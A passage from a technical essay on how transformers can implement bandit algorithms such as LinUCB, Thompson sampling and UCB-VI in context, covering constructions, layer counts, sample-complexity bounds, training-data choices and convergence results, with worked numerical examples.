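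The third head applies the penalty $\lambda w$. It uses the position entries to read only the current token, as it must. Its query is $(1,-(2t-1),1)$ and the key of token $i$ is $(1,1,i)$, so the score is $1-(2t-1)+i$, which equals 1 at the current token and is zero or negative at every earlier one. The value is $-\eta\lambda w$. The factor $1/i$ in the attention formula divides by $2t-1$ for all three heads.

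A one-dimensional example shows how the heads update $w$. Suppose the player has chosen the action $a=1$ twice and received rewards of 1 and 0, with $\lambda=1$ and $\eta=0.5$. In round 3, the current token is the fifth. The exact ridge estimate is $1/3$. Starting from $w=0$, the residuals are $-1$ and $0$. The second head adds $0.5\times1/5=0.1$ and the other two add nothing, so $w$ becomes 0.1. In the next layer, the residuals are $-0.9$ and $0.1$. The first head contributes $-0.01$, the second $0.09$ and the third $-0.01$, which brings $w$ to 0.17. Each layer removes 30% of the remaining distance to $1/3$.

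### Momentum and the number of layers

Convergence is much slower late in a long run. In a direction the history has barely covered, almost nothing but the penalty moves $w$, and dividing by $2t-1$ makes the penalty tiny. With the constants above, a layer at round 200 removes only about 1/800 of the error in such a direction. The number of layers needed therefore grows in proportion to $T$.

Momentum reduces this. Accelerated gradient descent, a standard method due to Nesterov, takes the gradient at a look-ahead point $u$ instead of at $w$:

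$$w_{\text{new}}=u-\eta\nabla L(u),\qquad u_{\text{new}}=w_{\text{new}}+\frac{\sqrt\kappa-1}{\sqrt\kappa+1}\,(w_{\text{new}}-w).$$

Here $L$ is the rescaled ridge loss and $\kappa$ bounds its condition number, the ratio of its largest to its smallest curvature. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of steps is proportional to $\kappa$ for plain gradient descent and to $\sqrt\kappa$ for accelerated gradient descent. In this problem $\kappa$ is at most $2T(B_a^2+\lambda)/\lambda$, where $B_a$ is the maximum length of an action, so acceleration reduces the depth from order $T$ to order $\sqrt T$.

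One layer can still perform a whole step. The three heads now compute the gradient at $u$, and a fourth head adds $u-w$, which changes the stored $w$ to $u-\eta\nabla L(u)$. The fourth head uses the squared positions to compute its score, $(2t-1)-(2t-1)^2+i^2$. This score is $2t-1$ at the current token and at most zero before it, so the head reads only the current token and cancels the division by $2t-1$. The MLP then uses $4d$ hidden units to compute the new look-ahead point and store a copy of $w$ for the next step. Every layer has the same weights, so each added layer performs another step.

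Lemma 21 of Lin and colleagues gives explicit layer counts. Let $B_w$ bound the length of $w^*$, let $B_r$ bound the noise in the rewards, and let $\varepsilon$ be the permitted error in the ridge estimate. Rounded up to whole numbers, the counts are

$$L_{\text{plain}}=\frac{4T(B_a^2+\lambda)}{\lambda}\,\log\frac{TB_a(B_aB_w+B_r)}{\lambda\varepsilon},$$

$$L_{\text{momentum}}=2\sqrt{\frac{2T(B_a^2+\lambda)}{\lambda}}\;\log\frac{\big(2T(B_a^2+\lambda)+\lambda\big)\,TB_a(B_aB_w+B_r)}{\lambda^2\varepsilon}.$$

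With $T=200$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and all the other constants set to 1, the layer count for the ridge estimate alone is $1600\times\log(40{,}000)$, or about 16,955, without momentum. With momentum it is $56.6\times\log(32{,}040{,}000)$, or about 978.

### From the estimate to soft LinUCB

LinUCB also needs each arm's confidence width, $\sqrt{a^\top A_t^{-1}a}$ with $A_t=\lambda I+\sum_{j<t}a_ja_j^\top$. The vector $A_t^{-1}a$ minimizes another quadratic function, $\tfrac12x^\top A_tx-\langle x,a\rangle$, so the same four heads can find it with small changes. The construction runs this search for all arms in parallel, with four heads per arm. With the example's constants, the search adds 639 layers.

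Two more layers finish the calculation. Attention heads compute each arm's estimated reward $\langle a,\hat w_t\rangle$ and squared width $\langle a,A_t^{-1}a\rangle$. An MLP then approximates the square root of the squared width with straight segments, using one ReLU unit for each bend, and another MLP adds $\alpha$ times the result to the estimated reward. The square root becomes infinitely steep at zero, so the proof keeps the squared widths away from zero by assuming that every action has at least some minimum length.

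The example uses 1,619 layers in total. The ridge estimate and the widths do not depend on each other, so a designer could run both searches in the same layers. This would take 639 fewer layers but four more heads per layer.

In the last step, choosing an arm, the proof replaces LinUCB with a softened version. Ordinary LinUCB gives probability 1 to the arm with the highest score and 0 to the others. Lin and colleagues measure the distance between two rules by their log-probabilities, since training maximises log-likelihood. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, and a transformer that ends in a softmax never outputs exactly 0, so no such transformer can be close to ordinary LinUCB by this measure.

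Near-ties are another problem. Suppose two arms have scores of 0.500 and 0.501, and small calculation errors reverse their order. The mistake barely reduces the reward, but a rule that always takes the highest score would give probability 0 to the arm that LinUCB plays. Soft LinUCB instead plays each arm with probability proportional to $\exp(\text{score}/\tau)$, with a small temperature $\tau$. With $\tau=0.01$, the two arms have probabilities of 0.475 and 0.525, and swapping their scores changes each log-probability by only 0.1.

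The log-probabilities from a softmax change by at most twice the largest change in its inputs. So if the layers compute each score to within $\varepsilon\tau/2$, every log-probability is right to within $\varepsilon$. This gives Theorem 8, which states that for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$, some transformer stays within $\varepsilon$ of soft LinUCB's log-probabilities for every arm in every round. With a suitable $\tau$ of order $1/\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, the softening adds at most about $\sqrt T$ to the total regret, less than LinUCB's own rate.

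The small temperature makes the accuracy requirement strict. For their regret guarantee, Lin and colleagues set the error in the log-probabilities to $1/T^3$. For ten arms in five dimensions, with $T=200$ and the other constants still at 1, the ridge estimate must be accurate to within about $3\times10^{-11}$. The ridge step then takes roughly 2,100 layers instead of 978. The increase is modest because the number of layers grows only logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks.

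### Thompson sampling and the matrix square root

For Thompson sampling, Lin and colleagues assume that the components of $w^*$ have independent Gaussian priors with mean 0 and variance $s_0^2$, and that the reward noise is Gaussian with variance $s^2$. Write

$$S_t=\frac{s^2}{s_0^2}I+\sum_{j<t}a_ja_j^\top,\qquad \mu_t=S_t^{-1}\sum_{j<t}r_ja_j.$$

The posterior of $w^*$ is then Gaussian with mean $\mu_t$ and covariance $s^2S_t^{-1}$. The mean is a ridge estimate with penalty $s^2/s_0^2$, so the layers described above can compute it.

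An ordinary program would now draw one vector from this posterior and play the arm that is best under that vector. A transformer's layers have no source of randomness, so they must instead compute each arm's probability of being best.

To set this up, write a posterior draw as $\mu_t+sS_t^{-1/2}z$, where $z$ is a vector of independent standard normal variables. For arm $k$ define $x_k=sS_t^{-1/2}a_k$ and $y_k=\langle\mu_t,a_k\rangle$. Arm $k$ is best in the draw when

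$$\langle x_k-x_j,\,z\rangle+y_k-y_j\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every other arm } j.$$

The probability of this event depends only on the vectors $x_1,\dots,x_K$ and the numbers $y_1,\dots,y_K$. The construction computes these, then uses an MLP to turn them into log-probabilities.

The vectors $x_k$ require a matrix square root. Lin and colleagues use a Padé approximation, which replaces a function with a sum of simple fractions. For an ordinary number it has the form

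$$\sqrt{1+x}\;\approx\;1+\sum_{j=1}^m\frac{\alpha_jx}{1+\beta_jx},\qquad \alpha_j=\frac{2}{2m+1}\sin^2\frac{j\pi}{2m+1},\quad \beta_j=\cos^2\frac{j\pi}{2m+1}.$$

With one term this is $1+\tfrac{x/2}{1+x/4}$. At $x=1$ it gives 1.4, and two terms give 1.4138, while the true value is 1.4142.

For a matrix, dividing by $1+\beta_jx$ becomes solving a system of linear equations, which accelerated gradient descent can do. The construction solves the systems for all $m$ terms and all $K$ arms at the same time, with four heads for each. This produces $S_t^{1/2}a_k$. Solving one more system multiplies this by $S_t^{-1}$, which gives $S_t^{-1/2}a_k$.

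The number of terms $m$ grows like $T^{1/4}$, which makes the network wider but not deeper. For $T=200$, an error of 0.01 and the other constants set to 1, the formula in the proof gives about 20 terms. With ten arms, that is about 800 heads in each of these layers.

### The assumptions behind the last step

With two arms, the final map gives the probability that arm 1 is best as $\Phi\big((y_1-y_2)/\|x_1-x_2\|\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. If the posterior means are 0.6 and 0.5 and their difference has a standard deviation of 0.2, the probability is $\Phi(0.5)=0.69$. With many arms there is no comparably simple formula, and the proof relies on two assumptions.

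Assumption B is that an MLP with $M_0$ hidden ReLU units and a bounded total output weight $C_0$ can approximate the logarithm of each probability. The proof first replaces very small probabilities with a fixed minimum, because their logarithms would otherwise have no lower bound. General theorems about neural networks guarantee that some finite $M_0$ is enough for a continuous function on a bounded region, but not that it is small. With ten arms in five dimensions, the function has 60 inputs, so the MLP for this last step may need to be large.

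Assumption C requires any two available arms to differ by at least a fixed distance $\eta$. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ could be arbitrarily close, the two-arm formula would divide by a number close to zero. Its output would then jump between 0 and 1 as $y_1-y_2$ changed sign, and no MLP of limited size can approximate such a jump.

The proof has a gap here because it uses the same separation $\eta$ for the actions $a_k$ and the vectors $x_k$. Assumption C separates the actions, but the MLP receives the vectors, which shrink as evidence accumulates. After 200 rounds mostly in one direction, the $x$ vectors of two actions that differ in that direction can be about 14 times closer together than the actions themselves. The proof could instead use a smaller separation of order $\eta/\sqrt T$, but $M_0$ depends on the separation, so the MLP may have to grow with $T$ in a way that the stated sizes do not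 show.

Theorem 10 is also weaker than Theorem 8. It holds with high probability instead of always, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. It is also one-sided, since it guarantees only that the transformer does not give any arm much less probability than Thompson sampling does. This is the direction that matters for the training loss.

### Sizes, and the extension to states

The table lists the sizes in Theorems 8, 10 and 12. The symbol $\tilde O$ hides logarithms and constants of the bandit problem, such as the bounds on the actions and the noise. The informal statement of Theorem 10 also hides $M_0$, but the table includes it, as the formal version does.

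| Algorithm | Layers | Heads per layer | Numbers per token | Hidden units per MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft LinUCB | $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ | at most $4K$ | $O(dK)$ | $\tilde O\big(d+K\sqrt{Td/(\tau\varepsilon)}\big)$ |
| Thompson sampling | $\tilde O(\sqrt T)$ | $\tilde O(KT^{1/4})$ | $\tilde O(dKT^{1/4})$ | $\tilde O\big(K(dT^{1/4}+M_0)\big)$ |
| Soft UCB-VI | $2H+8$ | $O(HS^2K)$ | $O(HS^2K)$ | $O(N^2HS^2K)$ |

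UCB-VI extends UCB to problems with $S$ states, over $N$ episodes of $H$ steps each. It counts how often each action in each state led to each next state, adds a bonus to rarely tried actions, and works backwards from the last step to find the best plan. The transformer can copy the soft version of UCB-VI exactly, because counts are whole numbers and an MLP can look up every possible fraction in a table with about $N^2$ entries. This doesn't require a long search for a minimum, so the depth depends on $H$ and not on $T$. However, the proof's formula for the maximum is wrong for three or more actions. For example, it gives 2 for the values 1, 0 and 1. Comparing the values in pairs repairs the proof, but each of the $H$ backward steps then needs about $\log_2K$ layers for the comparison instead of one.

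### What an eight-layer network can be doing

Lin and colleagues trained a network with 8 layers, 4 heads per layer and 32 numbers per token to copy LinUCB. On a linear bandit with ten arms in five dimensions, it came close to LinUCB over 200 rounds.

This network cannot be running the construction as written. Each layer of the construction makes one gradient step, so eight layers allow at most eight steps, but the ridge estimate alone needs about 978. The experiment's own constants would raise that number, since its actions could be as long as $\sqrt5$. The network's width doesn't match the construction either. For ten arms in five dimensions, the construction uses 40 heads per layer and 254 numbers per token, including 50 for the list of arms.

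The 978 layers are enough for one particular method under worst-case assumptions about the history, but a transformer doesn't necessarily need that many. The network may therefore still be computing LinUCB.

Much shorter constructions may exist. In five dimensions, LinUCB depends on the past only through the matrix $\sum a_ja_j^\top$, which has 15 distinct entries, and the vector $\sum r_ja_j$, which has five. An MLP could approximately form the products for each round, an attention layer could average them, and the remaining layers could approximate the map from these 20 numbers and the round number to the ten scores. Such a network would compute the same rule without gradient descent. It is unknown whether the trained network does anything like this, because Lin and colleagues compared its behaviour with LinUCB's but did not examine its internal calculations.

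Thompson sampling has alternatives of this kind too. Under the posterior, the arms' rewards are jointly Gaussian, with means $y_k$ and covariances $s^2a_j^\top S_t^{-1}a_k$. The confidence-width step of LinUCB already produces vectors of the form $S_t^{-1}a_k$, so a network could obtain these covariances by taking inner products, without computing a matrix square root. The final MLP would then take different inputs, and Assumption B would have to change accordingly. Failing to find a Padé approximation inside a trained network is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't carry out Thompson sampling.

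### What existence proofs leave open

Theorem 8 holds for every history within its bounds, however the rewards were generated, so a network that implemented the construction would handle a new reward distribution as well as soft LinUCB does. Lin and colleagues report that their trained transformers did not generalise well when the reward distribution shifted. This suggests that the transformers learned a procedure that agrees with the teacher on familiar tasks but is narrower than the general algorithm.

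The theorems also cover a different setting from some of the experiments. Theorem 10 gives weights for Thompson sampling only with Gaussian priors and Gaussian noise, but the network that matched Thompson sampling in practice was trained on bandits with rewards of 0 or 1. The trained networks also used layer normalisation, which rescales each token after every attention and MLP step, whereas the constructions omit it and depend on exact arithmetic.

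The most important difference between these constructions and language models is that the constructions use ReLU attention. Language models typically use softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. ReLU makes it easy for a head to give earlier tokens a weight of exactly zero and for a pair of heads to compute a signed sum without error, and the constructions depend on both.

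ReLU attention also has a weakness. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) points out that it does not naturally compute averages, because repeating the whole input would double the output. Lin and colleagues correct for this with the factor $1/i$.

Softmax heads can approximate the signed sum. When the scores are very small, softmax weights are almost linear in them, so the difference between two heads with opposite queries is close to a signed sum. But because the weights always add up to 1, this difference also subtracts the average score, which further heads or layers would have to add back. A proof would need to track the resulting errors through hundreds of layers, and Theorems 8, 10 and 12 do not include this analysis.

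General results on expressive power don't establish that the bandit constructions carry over from ReLU to softmax attention. *Sliced ReLU attention* (2025) proves that ReLU attention is at least as expressive as softmax attention at mapping sequences to sequences. Transferring the constructions would require the converse, that softmax attention can reproduce what ReLU attention does, with a limit on the number of layers. Universal approximation theorems suggest that some softmax transformer could approximate soft LinUCB for histories of a fixed length, but not that it would be of a practical size.

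Lin and colleagues say they chose ReLU for technical reasons and expect both ReLU and softmax attention to perform well in practice. They cite several studies in which ReLU transformers performed about as well as softmax ones. The expectation is reasonable, but their own trained networks also used ReLU attention, so neither their theorems nor their experiments test it for bandits.

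## How much data training needs, and what happens when the model acts

The argument that best-action labels lead to Thompson sampling assumes that the model fits the labels exactly on every history. Lee and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that the average error over the training histories goes to zero with unlimited data. A finite training set leaves some error, and a model with a low average error can still be badly wrong on histories that are rare in training. Those histories may become common once the model chooses its own actions, because one odd choice creates an unusual history, and the model's next choice may then be worse.

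### What Theorem 6 guarantees

Theorem 6 of Lin and colleagues limits how much reward these errors can cost. Suppose the trainer has $n$ histories of $T$ rounds, each from a freshly drawn task, with rewards between −1 and 1. The trained model $\hat q$ is the one that gives the labels the highest likelihood among all models in some class. Write $V(\cdot)$ for expected total reward, averaged over the task distribution, and $\bar\pi$ for the averaged teacher, which is the ideal result of training. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training data,

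$$\big|V(\hat q)-V(\bar\pi)\big|\;\le\; c\,T^2\sqrt{\mathcal R}\,\left(\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N\,T/\delta)}{n}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_{\text{real}}}\right),$$

where $c$ is a universal constant.

The term $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ measures how well the class can represent the averaged teacher (approximate realisability). If some model in the class always gives the label at least 99% of the probability that the averaged teacher gives it, $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$ is at most $\log(1/0.99)$, or about 0.01. The attention-layer constructions keep this term small. For soft LinUCB, their error of $1/T^3$ adds $T^2\sqrt{1/T^3}=\sqrt T$ to the bound. This is no more than LinUCB's own regret rate, which is why the proof requires such high accuracy.

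The covering number $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the class. A transformer's weights can take infinitely many values, but many settings behave almost identically. $\mathcal N$ is the smallest number of representative models such that every model in the class agrees with one of them to within $1/(nT)^2$ in every log-probability, on every history. For a network with $L$ layers, $M$ heads per layer, $D$ numbers per token and $D'$ hidden units per MLP, $\log\mathcal N$ is at most of order $L^2D(MD+D')$, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound is roughly the number of weights times the number of layers. The factor of $L$ appears because a small change in one weight can grow in every later layer, so a deep network needs more closely spaced representatives.

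Here $n$ is the number of histories, not labels. A training set of 100,000 histories with 200 rounds each contains 20 million labels, but all the labels within a history concern the same task. The proof therefore treats each round number separately, with $n$ independent examples for each.

### Where the square of the horizon comes from

The first of the proof's three steps bounds the error on the training histories, using the squared Hellinger distance between two sets of action probabilities, $\sum_a(\sqrt{p(a)}-\sqrt{q(a)})^2$. A model far from the averaged teacher is very unlikely to give $n$ independent labels a higher likelihood than the teacher does. Applying this to all $\mathcal N$ representatives and all $T$ rounds shows that the squared distances over the rounds sum to at most about $T\big(\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)/n+\varepsilon_{\text{real}}\big)$.

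The proof next moves from the training histories to those that the averaged teacher would produce by acting. It does this by weighting each training history by how much more often it occurs under the averaged teacher. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then separates the weights from the errors, which gives the factor $\sqrt{\mathcal R}$. The unsquared distances therefore add up to at most order $T\sqrt{\mathcal R}$ times the bracket in Theorem 6.

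The last step converts distances into differences in reward. It uses a player that follows the averaged teacher for the first $t$ rounds and the trained model afterwards. Increasing $t$ by one changes how the player acts in a single round. If the choice in that round differs, every later round may also differ, so the total reward can change by up to $2T$. Summing over the rounds adds a second factor of $T$.

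This is pessimistic for bandits because the proof also covers problems where one mistake ruins the rest of the run. In a bandit, a wrong choice reduces the reward for that round but leaves the arms unchanged, so the player can usually recover.

A different analysis removes one of the factors when the teacher also chooses the actions in the histories, as in Algorithm Distillation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) treats each complete history as a single observation. For a deterministic teacher in a finite class $\Pi$, the squared Hellinger distance between the model's complete histories and the teacher's is at most $2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$ for any horizon. Since total rewards differ by at most $2T$, the expected loss of reward is at most $2T\sqrt{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$.

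The difference is large in practice. For a class of only 1,000 models that includes the teacher, with $n=100{,}000$, $T=200$ and $\delta=0.05$, Theorem 6 with $c=1$ gives a bound of 493, which is useless because total rewards can't differ by more than 400. The whole-history bound is 5.6. Algorithm Distillation may therefore need far less data than Theorem 6 suggests. The argument does not apply to a DPT, because its labels are not the actions in its histories.

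### The regret bounds in numbers

Lin and colleagues combine Theorem 6 with the constructions to obtain regret bounds. Theorem 9 covers a transformer that learns from soft LinUCB's own histories, on linear bandits with $K$ actions in $d$ dimensions. Its Bayesian regret is at most of order

$$d\sqrt T\log T+T^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \log\mathcal N\lesssim T^{3.5}d^2K^3\log n,$$

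where $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The first term is LinUCB's own regret and the second is the cost of imperfect imitation.

In the main experiment, $T=200$, $d=5$, $K=10$ and $n=100{,}000$. With constants dropped, the first term is about 375 and the second about $7\times10^8$. Regret cannot exceed 400 when rewards lie between −1 and 1, so Theorem 9 gives no useful guarantee for the network in this experiment. The second term would fall below 400 only with about $10^{18}$ histories. The theorem still shows that the imitation error shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and that the data requirement is polynomial in the horizon, the dimension and the number of actions.

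A trainer can get a much better guarantee for a particular model by running it. If the model plays 10,000 fresh simulated tasks, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true Bayesian regret within 5.4 of the measured average, with 95% confidence. The guarantee requires no assumption about the network or how it learned, though it applies only to the task distribution in the simulation.

Theorem 11 is the corresponding result for best-action labels and Thompson sampling, with a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. The regret is at most of order

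$$d\sqrt T\log(Td)+\sqrt{\mathcal R}\,T^2\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N T/\delta)}{n}},\qquad \log\mathcal N\lesssim T^{5/4}K^2d\,\big(M_0+K\sqrt T\,d\big)\log n.$$

Even if we leave out $M_0$, the unknown size of the construction's last MLP, the second term is about 7 million times $\sqrt{\mathcal R}$ for the same values of $T$, $d$, $K$ and $n$.

### The distribution ratio

The factor $\mathcal R$ compares the averaged teacher $\bar\pi$ with the data-collecting algorithm $\pi_0$:

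$$\mathcal R=\mathbb E\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\bar\pi(a_t\mid H_{t-1})}{\pi_0(a_t\mid H_{t-1})}\right],$$

where the expectation is over tasks and over the histories that $\bar\pi$ produces in them. To keep the error bound fixed, $n$ has to grow in proportion to $\mathcal R$.

In Algorithm Distillation the two algorithms are the same, so every fraction is 1 and $\mathcal R=1$. For a DPT, $\bar\pi$ is Thompson sampling, and the ratio depends on how the data were collected.

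Suppose the histories for a five-armed bandit are collected by choosing arms uniformly at random. Each round then multiplies the ratio, on average, by $5\sum_a\bar\pi(a\mid H)^2$. This factor is 1 when Thompson sampling gives every arm the same probability, and it grows as Thompson sampling learns which arm is best and its histories look less like random play. When Thompson sampling gives one arm a probability of 0.9 and divides the rest equally, the factor is 4.06, and a hundred such rounds multiply the ratio by about $10^{61}$.

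Including a modest share of Thompson sampling histories in the training data avoids this. If that share is $\alpha$, every history is at least $\alpha$ times as probable in the training data as under Thompson sampling. The ratio of its probability under Thompson sampling to its probability in the training data is therefore at most $1/\alpha$, and so is $\mathcal R$. If $\alpha=0.1$, then $\sqrt{\mathcal R}$ is at most 3.2.

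This works only if the trainer assigns each history to one player, either Thompson sampling or the random player, from beginning to end. If the trainer instead tosses a coin in every round to decide which one acts, the mixed player chooses an arm with a probability of only about 0.6 when Thompson sampling is nearly certain of it. Each such round multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 1.67, so over 200 such rounds the ratio grows by a factor of about $10^{44}$.

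### Experiments on familiar tasks

Lin and colleagues tested the effect of the ratio by varying the training data in their five-armed experiment with best-action labels. Thompson sampling produced 0, 10, 50 or 100 percent of the 100,000 training histories, and a random player produced the rest. Each model then played 200 rounds in each of 500 simulations, and the researchers compared its regret with Thompson sampling's. Larger ratios led to higher regret, as the theory predicts.

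However, the model trained only on random play did better than the theory would suggest, tracking Thompson sampling for about the first 30 rounds. A likely reason is that the ideal output depends only on each arm's numbers of successes and failures, not their order, and early in a run random play still produces many of the relevant combinations. In about one in 900 random histories, a single arm has taken at least half of the first 30 plays, so a set of 100,000 contains over a hundred examples. After 200 rounds, fewer than one in $10^{19}$ random histories are that lopsided, whereas a good player's history usually is. The model must then extrapolate from training histories in which no arm dominates.

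Lee and colleagues dealt with this problem without using a skilled collector. In their five-armed experiment, with Gaussian reward noise of standard deviation 0.3, they drew random action frequencies for each training history and mixed in extra weight on one randomly chosen arm. Lopsided histories are therefore common in the training data, although the favoured arm is usually not the best. The choice of frequencies does not depend on the task, so the data are still compliant. Over 500 rounds on 200 new tasks, the model's regret matched that of UCB and Thompson sampling.

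In Lin and colleagues' LinUCB experiment, LinUCB was both the teacher and the collector. With reward noise of standard deviation 1.5, the model had lower regret than Thompson sampling and greedy play, but slightly higher regret than LinUCB. They attribute this gap to the network's limited capacity, since the model they trained to imitate UCB on five separate arms showed no such gap.

In both the LinUCB experiment and the test by Lee and colleagues, the Thompson sampler used a Gaussian prior although the unknown quantities were uniformly distributed, so neither comparison used exact Thompson sampling for the task distribution. A model that matches or beats this baseline explores well, but that result doesn't show that its probabilities are the correct posterior probabilities.

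### Training on the model's own histories

If the mismatch arises because another player collected the data, the trainer can let the model collect some of it. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) do this in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*. For the first 50 of the 130 training iterations in their main setup, a fixed rule generates all the histories. After that, it generates a third of them and the current model generates the rest. The label is always the task's best action, so the second phase resembles Ortega and colleagues' counterfactual teaching.

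The Bayesian argument survives this change, because the model sees only the history and its actions are therefore compliant.

We can use the $1/\alpha$ argument to see why the method should help. If the model already behaved like Thompson sampling, two-thirds of the training histories would come from Thompson sampling, and $\mathcal R$ would be at most 1.5. This is circular as a proof, because we have assumed that the model is already good. But training could plausibly make it good in stages, since a model that is accurate for 30 rounds generates the realistic 30-round histories it needs to learn round 31.

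Test regret after iteration 50 was clearly lower with self-generated histories than without them in the experiments on linear bandits, an inventory problem, and a DPT on bandits with 20 arms. On a multi-armed bandit, performance was about the same when the fixed rule played 10%, 33% or 66% of the histories in the second phase, but worse at 90%. The choice of fixed rule had little effect on the final result.

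Wang and colleagues also give a bound in which the mismatch enters through a distance between histories (the Wasserstein distance) instead of a ratio. If the fixed rule plays a share $\kappa$ of the histories, the mismatch contributes

$$\kappa T\,W(\text{fixed rule},\text{final model})+(1-\kappa)T\,W(\text{generating model},\text{final model}),$$

up to constants. The second distance is small if the model has nearly stopped changing. With $\kappa=1/3$, however, a third of the original mismatch term remains, so this bound alone doesn't account for the improvement. Setting $\kappa=0$ would remove it, but generating histories with a transformer takes longer than with a simple rule.

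The training data now change whenever the model does, so training can oscillate instead of settling. This is an example of *performative prediction*, in which a model influences the data it has to predict. Wang and colleagues saw no oscillation and argue that a flexible enough model should avoid it, since every set of histories has the same ideal predictor. The argument is informal, and a small network that has to give up accuracy on some histories to gain it on others could still oscillate. *OMGPT* (2025), which applies the method to business decisions, keeps the same procedure and argument. It also reports that the model's action sequences move towards those of the ideal predictor during training, which is a reason to favour recently generated histories.

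Self-generated histories don't help if the ideal model fails to explore. This can happen with continuous actions and a squared-error loss, for which the ideal output is the posterior mean of the best action. Suppose an action is a number $a$ between −1 and 1, and the reward is $wa$ plus noise, where $w$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The best action is $w$, so its posterior mean starts at 0. Playing 0 yields only noise, so the estimate never changes, and the model averages 1 less reward per round than the best action would. A model trained with cross-entropy on the two candidate actions would try one of them at random and learn from the result.

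Wang and colleagues prove that squared error can lead to linear regret in this way, both in a linear bandit and in a pricing problem, but their trained models did not show this failure. They suggest that a real network's small errors provide some accidental exploration. In the example, a model that plays 0.1 instead of 0 gradually learns the sign of $w$. They also suggest adding occasional random actions, which is safer than relying on errors.

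Their results show that cross-entropy training does not always produce exact Thompson sampling. On a 20-arm bandit with only four possible tasks, the trained transformer had lower regret than posterior sampling with the true prior, because it chose better actions in the early rounds.

Some models must be trained on a fixed set of recorded histories, without a simulator. *In-Context Curiosity* (2025) finds that DPTs trained on biased data pick up spurious correlations, even in bandits, and adds a term to the training loss that encourages exploration. The added term narrowed the performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar bandits but could not fully replace exploratory data. *From Weak Data to Strong Policy* (2026) uses no action labels. Its model learns to predict each action's total future reward and takes the action with the highest prediction, so the argument that training on best-action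 labels leads to Thompson sampling no longer applies.

### Whether gradient descent finds the solution

All of these bounds describe the model with the highest likelihood, and the trainer has to find it by gradient descent. A proof that gradient descent succeeds is much harder, and the existing ones cover simpler algorithms. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, prove convergence for a transformer that learns to carry out SARSA, a standard method for problems with states. SARSA estimates the value of each action in each state as $\langle w,\phi\rangle$, where the vector $\phi$ describes the state and action. After $m$ steps it updates

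$$w\leftarrow w+\frac{\eta}{m}\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\big(r_{i+1}+\gamma\langle w,\phi_{i+1}\rangle-\langle w,\phi_i\rangle\big)\phi_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\gamma$ discounts future rewards. The bracket measures how much better a step turned out than the current estimate predicted.

Liang and Lai's transformer is a single block of linear attention, without softmax or ReLU. It reads the last $m$ steps and the current $w$, and training minimises the squared distance between its output and the correct new $w$. They show that if the weights start close enough to a setting that computes the update exactly, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges to such a setting, and the loss shrinks exponentially. This result requires training problems varied enough that every relevant error in the weights affects the loss. They prove a similar result for actor-critic methods, which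 update a policy alongside the value estimates.

The restriction to nearby starting points may be stricter than necessary. In the experiments, the relevant weights started at small random values and matched the theoretical construction almost exactly after training on 5,000 random problems. On 100 new problems, the trained model closely tracked SARSA. With linear attention replaced, a version with two ReLU heads also matched the teacher, but a single ReLU head and softmax versions did not. The bandit constructions also use ReLU heads in pairs.

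These results are still far from Thompson sampling or UCB. The transformer only updates the value estimates. In the SARSA experiments, a separate hand-written rule chooses actions from these estimates, picking at random 10% of the time, and all the exploration comes from that rule. A proof for Thompson sampling would have to show that training many nonlinear layers produces the right probability for every arm, and a proof for UCB would have to show that it produces the right bonus for uncertainty. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (2026) extends this work to Q-learning, another method based on value estimates, so the evidence that gradient descent can find either exploration rule still comes from experiments.

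## Choosing the training tasks, which serve as the prior

The trainer of a DPT sets the prior implicitly, by writing a program that generates tasks. The frequency of each kind of task determines how the ideal model responds to every history. In the two-armed example, B is good in 40% of the training tasks, so the ideal model chooses B first 40% of the time. If the trainer makes B good in 70% of tasks, that rises to 70%, with no change to the loss or the network.

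Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, point out that we can read a model's output on an empty history as its prior. However, that output only gives the prior probability that each arm is best, and the response to later evidence depends on the rest of the task distribution. Suppose B succeeds with probability 0.55 in good tasks and 0.45 in bad ones, instead of 0.8 and 0.2. The ideal model still chooses B first 40% of the time, but one success with B raises the probability of choosing it again to only 0.45, instead of 0.73, because a success is much weaker evidence about which kind of task this is.

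### Structure that the model learns from the tasks

A transformer can perform much better when its training tasks closely match the later tasks. This explains how the DPT in the linear-bandit experiment nearly matched LinUCB, even though its data came from a Thompson sampler that treated the arms as unrelated. Lee and colleagues drew a feature vector $\phi(a)$ for each of the ten arms once and kept it fixed. For each task they drew a new two-dimensional vector $w$, and the mean reward of arm $a$ was $\langle w,\phi(a)\rangle$. The same arms therefore tended to be good together in every task, and the DPT could learn this pattern even though it never received the feature vectors.

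If $w$ has $d$ independent Gaussian components with mean 0 and variance $1/d$, the mean rewards of arms $a$ and $b$ have prior covariance $\langle\phi(a),\phi(b)\rangle/d$. With $d=2$, reward noise of variance 1, and two arms whose feature vectors have length 1 and are 60 degrees apart, each mean reward has prior variance 0.5 and their covariance is 0.25. A reward of 3 from arm $a$ then raises the ideal model's posterior mean for $a$ from 0 to $3\times0.5/1.5=1$ and for $b$ from 0 to $3\times0.25/1.5=0.5$, even though $b$ has not been tried. The Thompson sampler that collected the data would have left the posterior mean of $b$ at 0.

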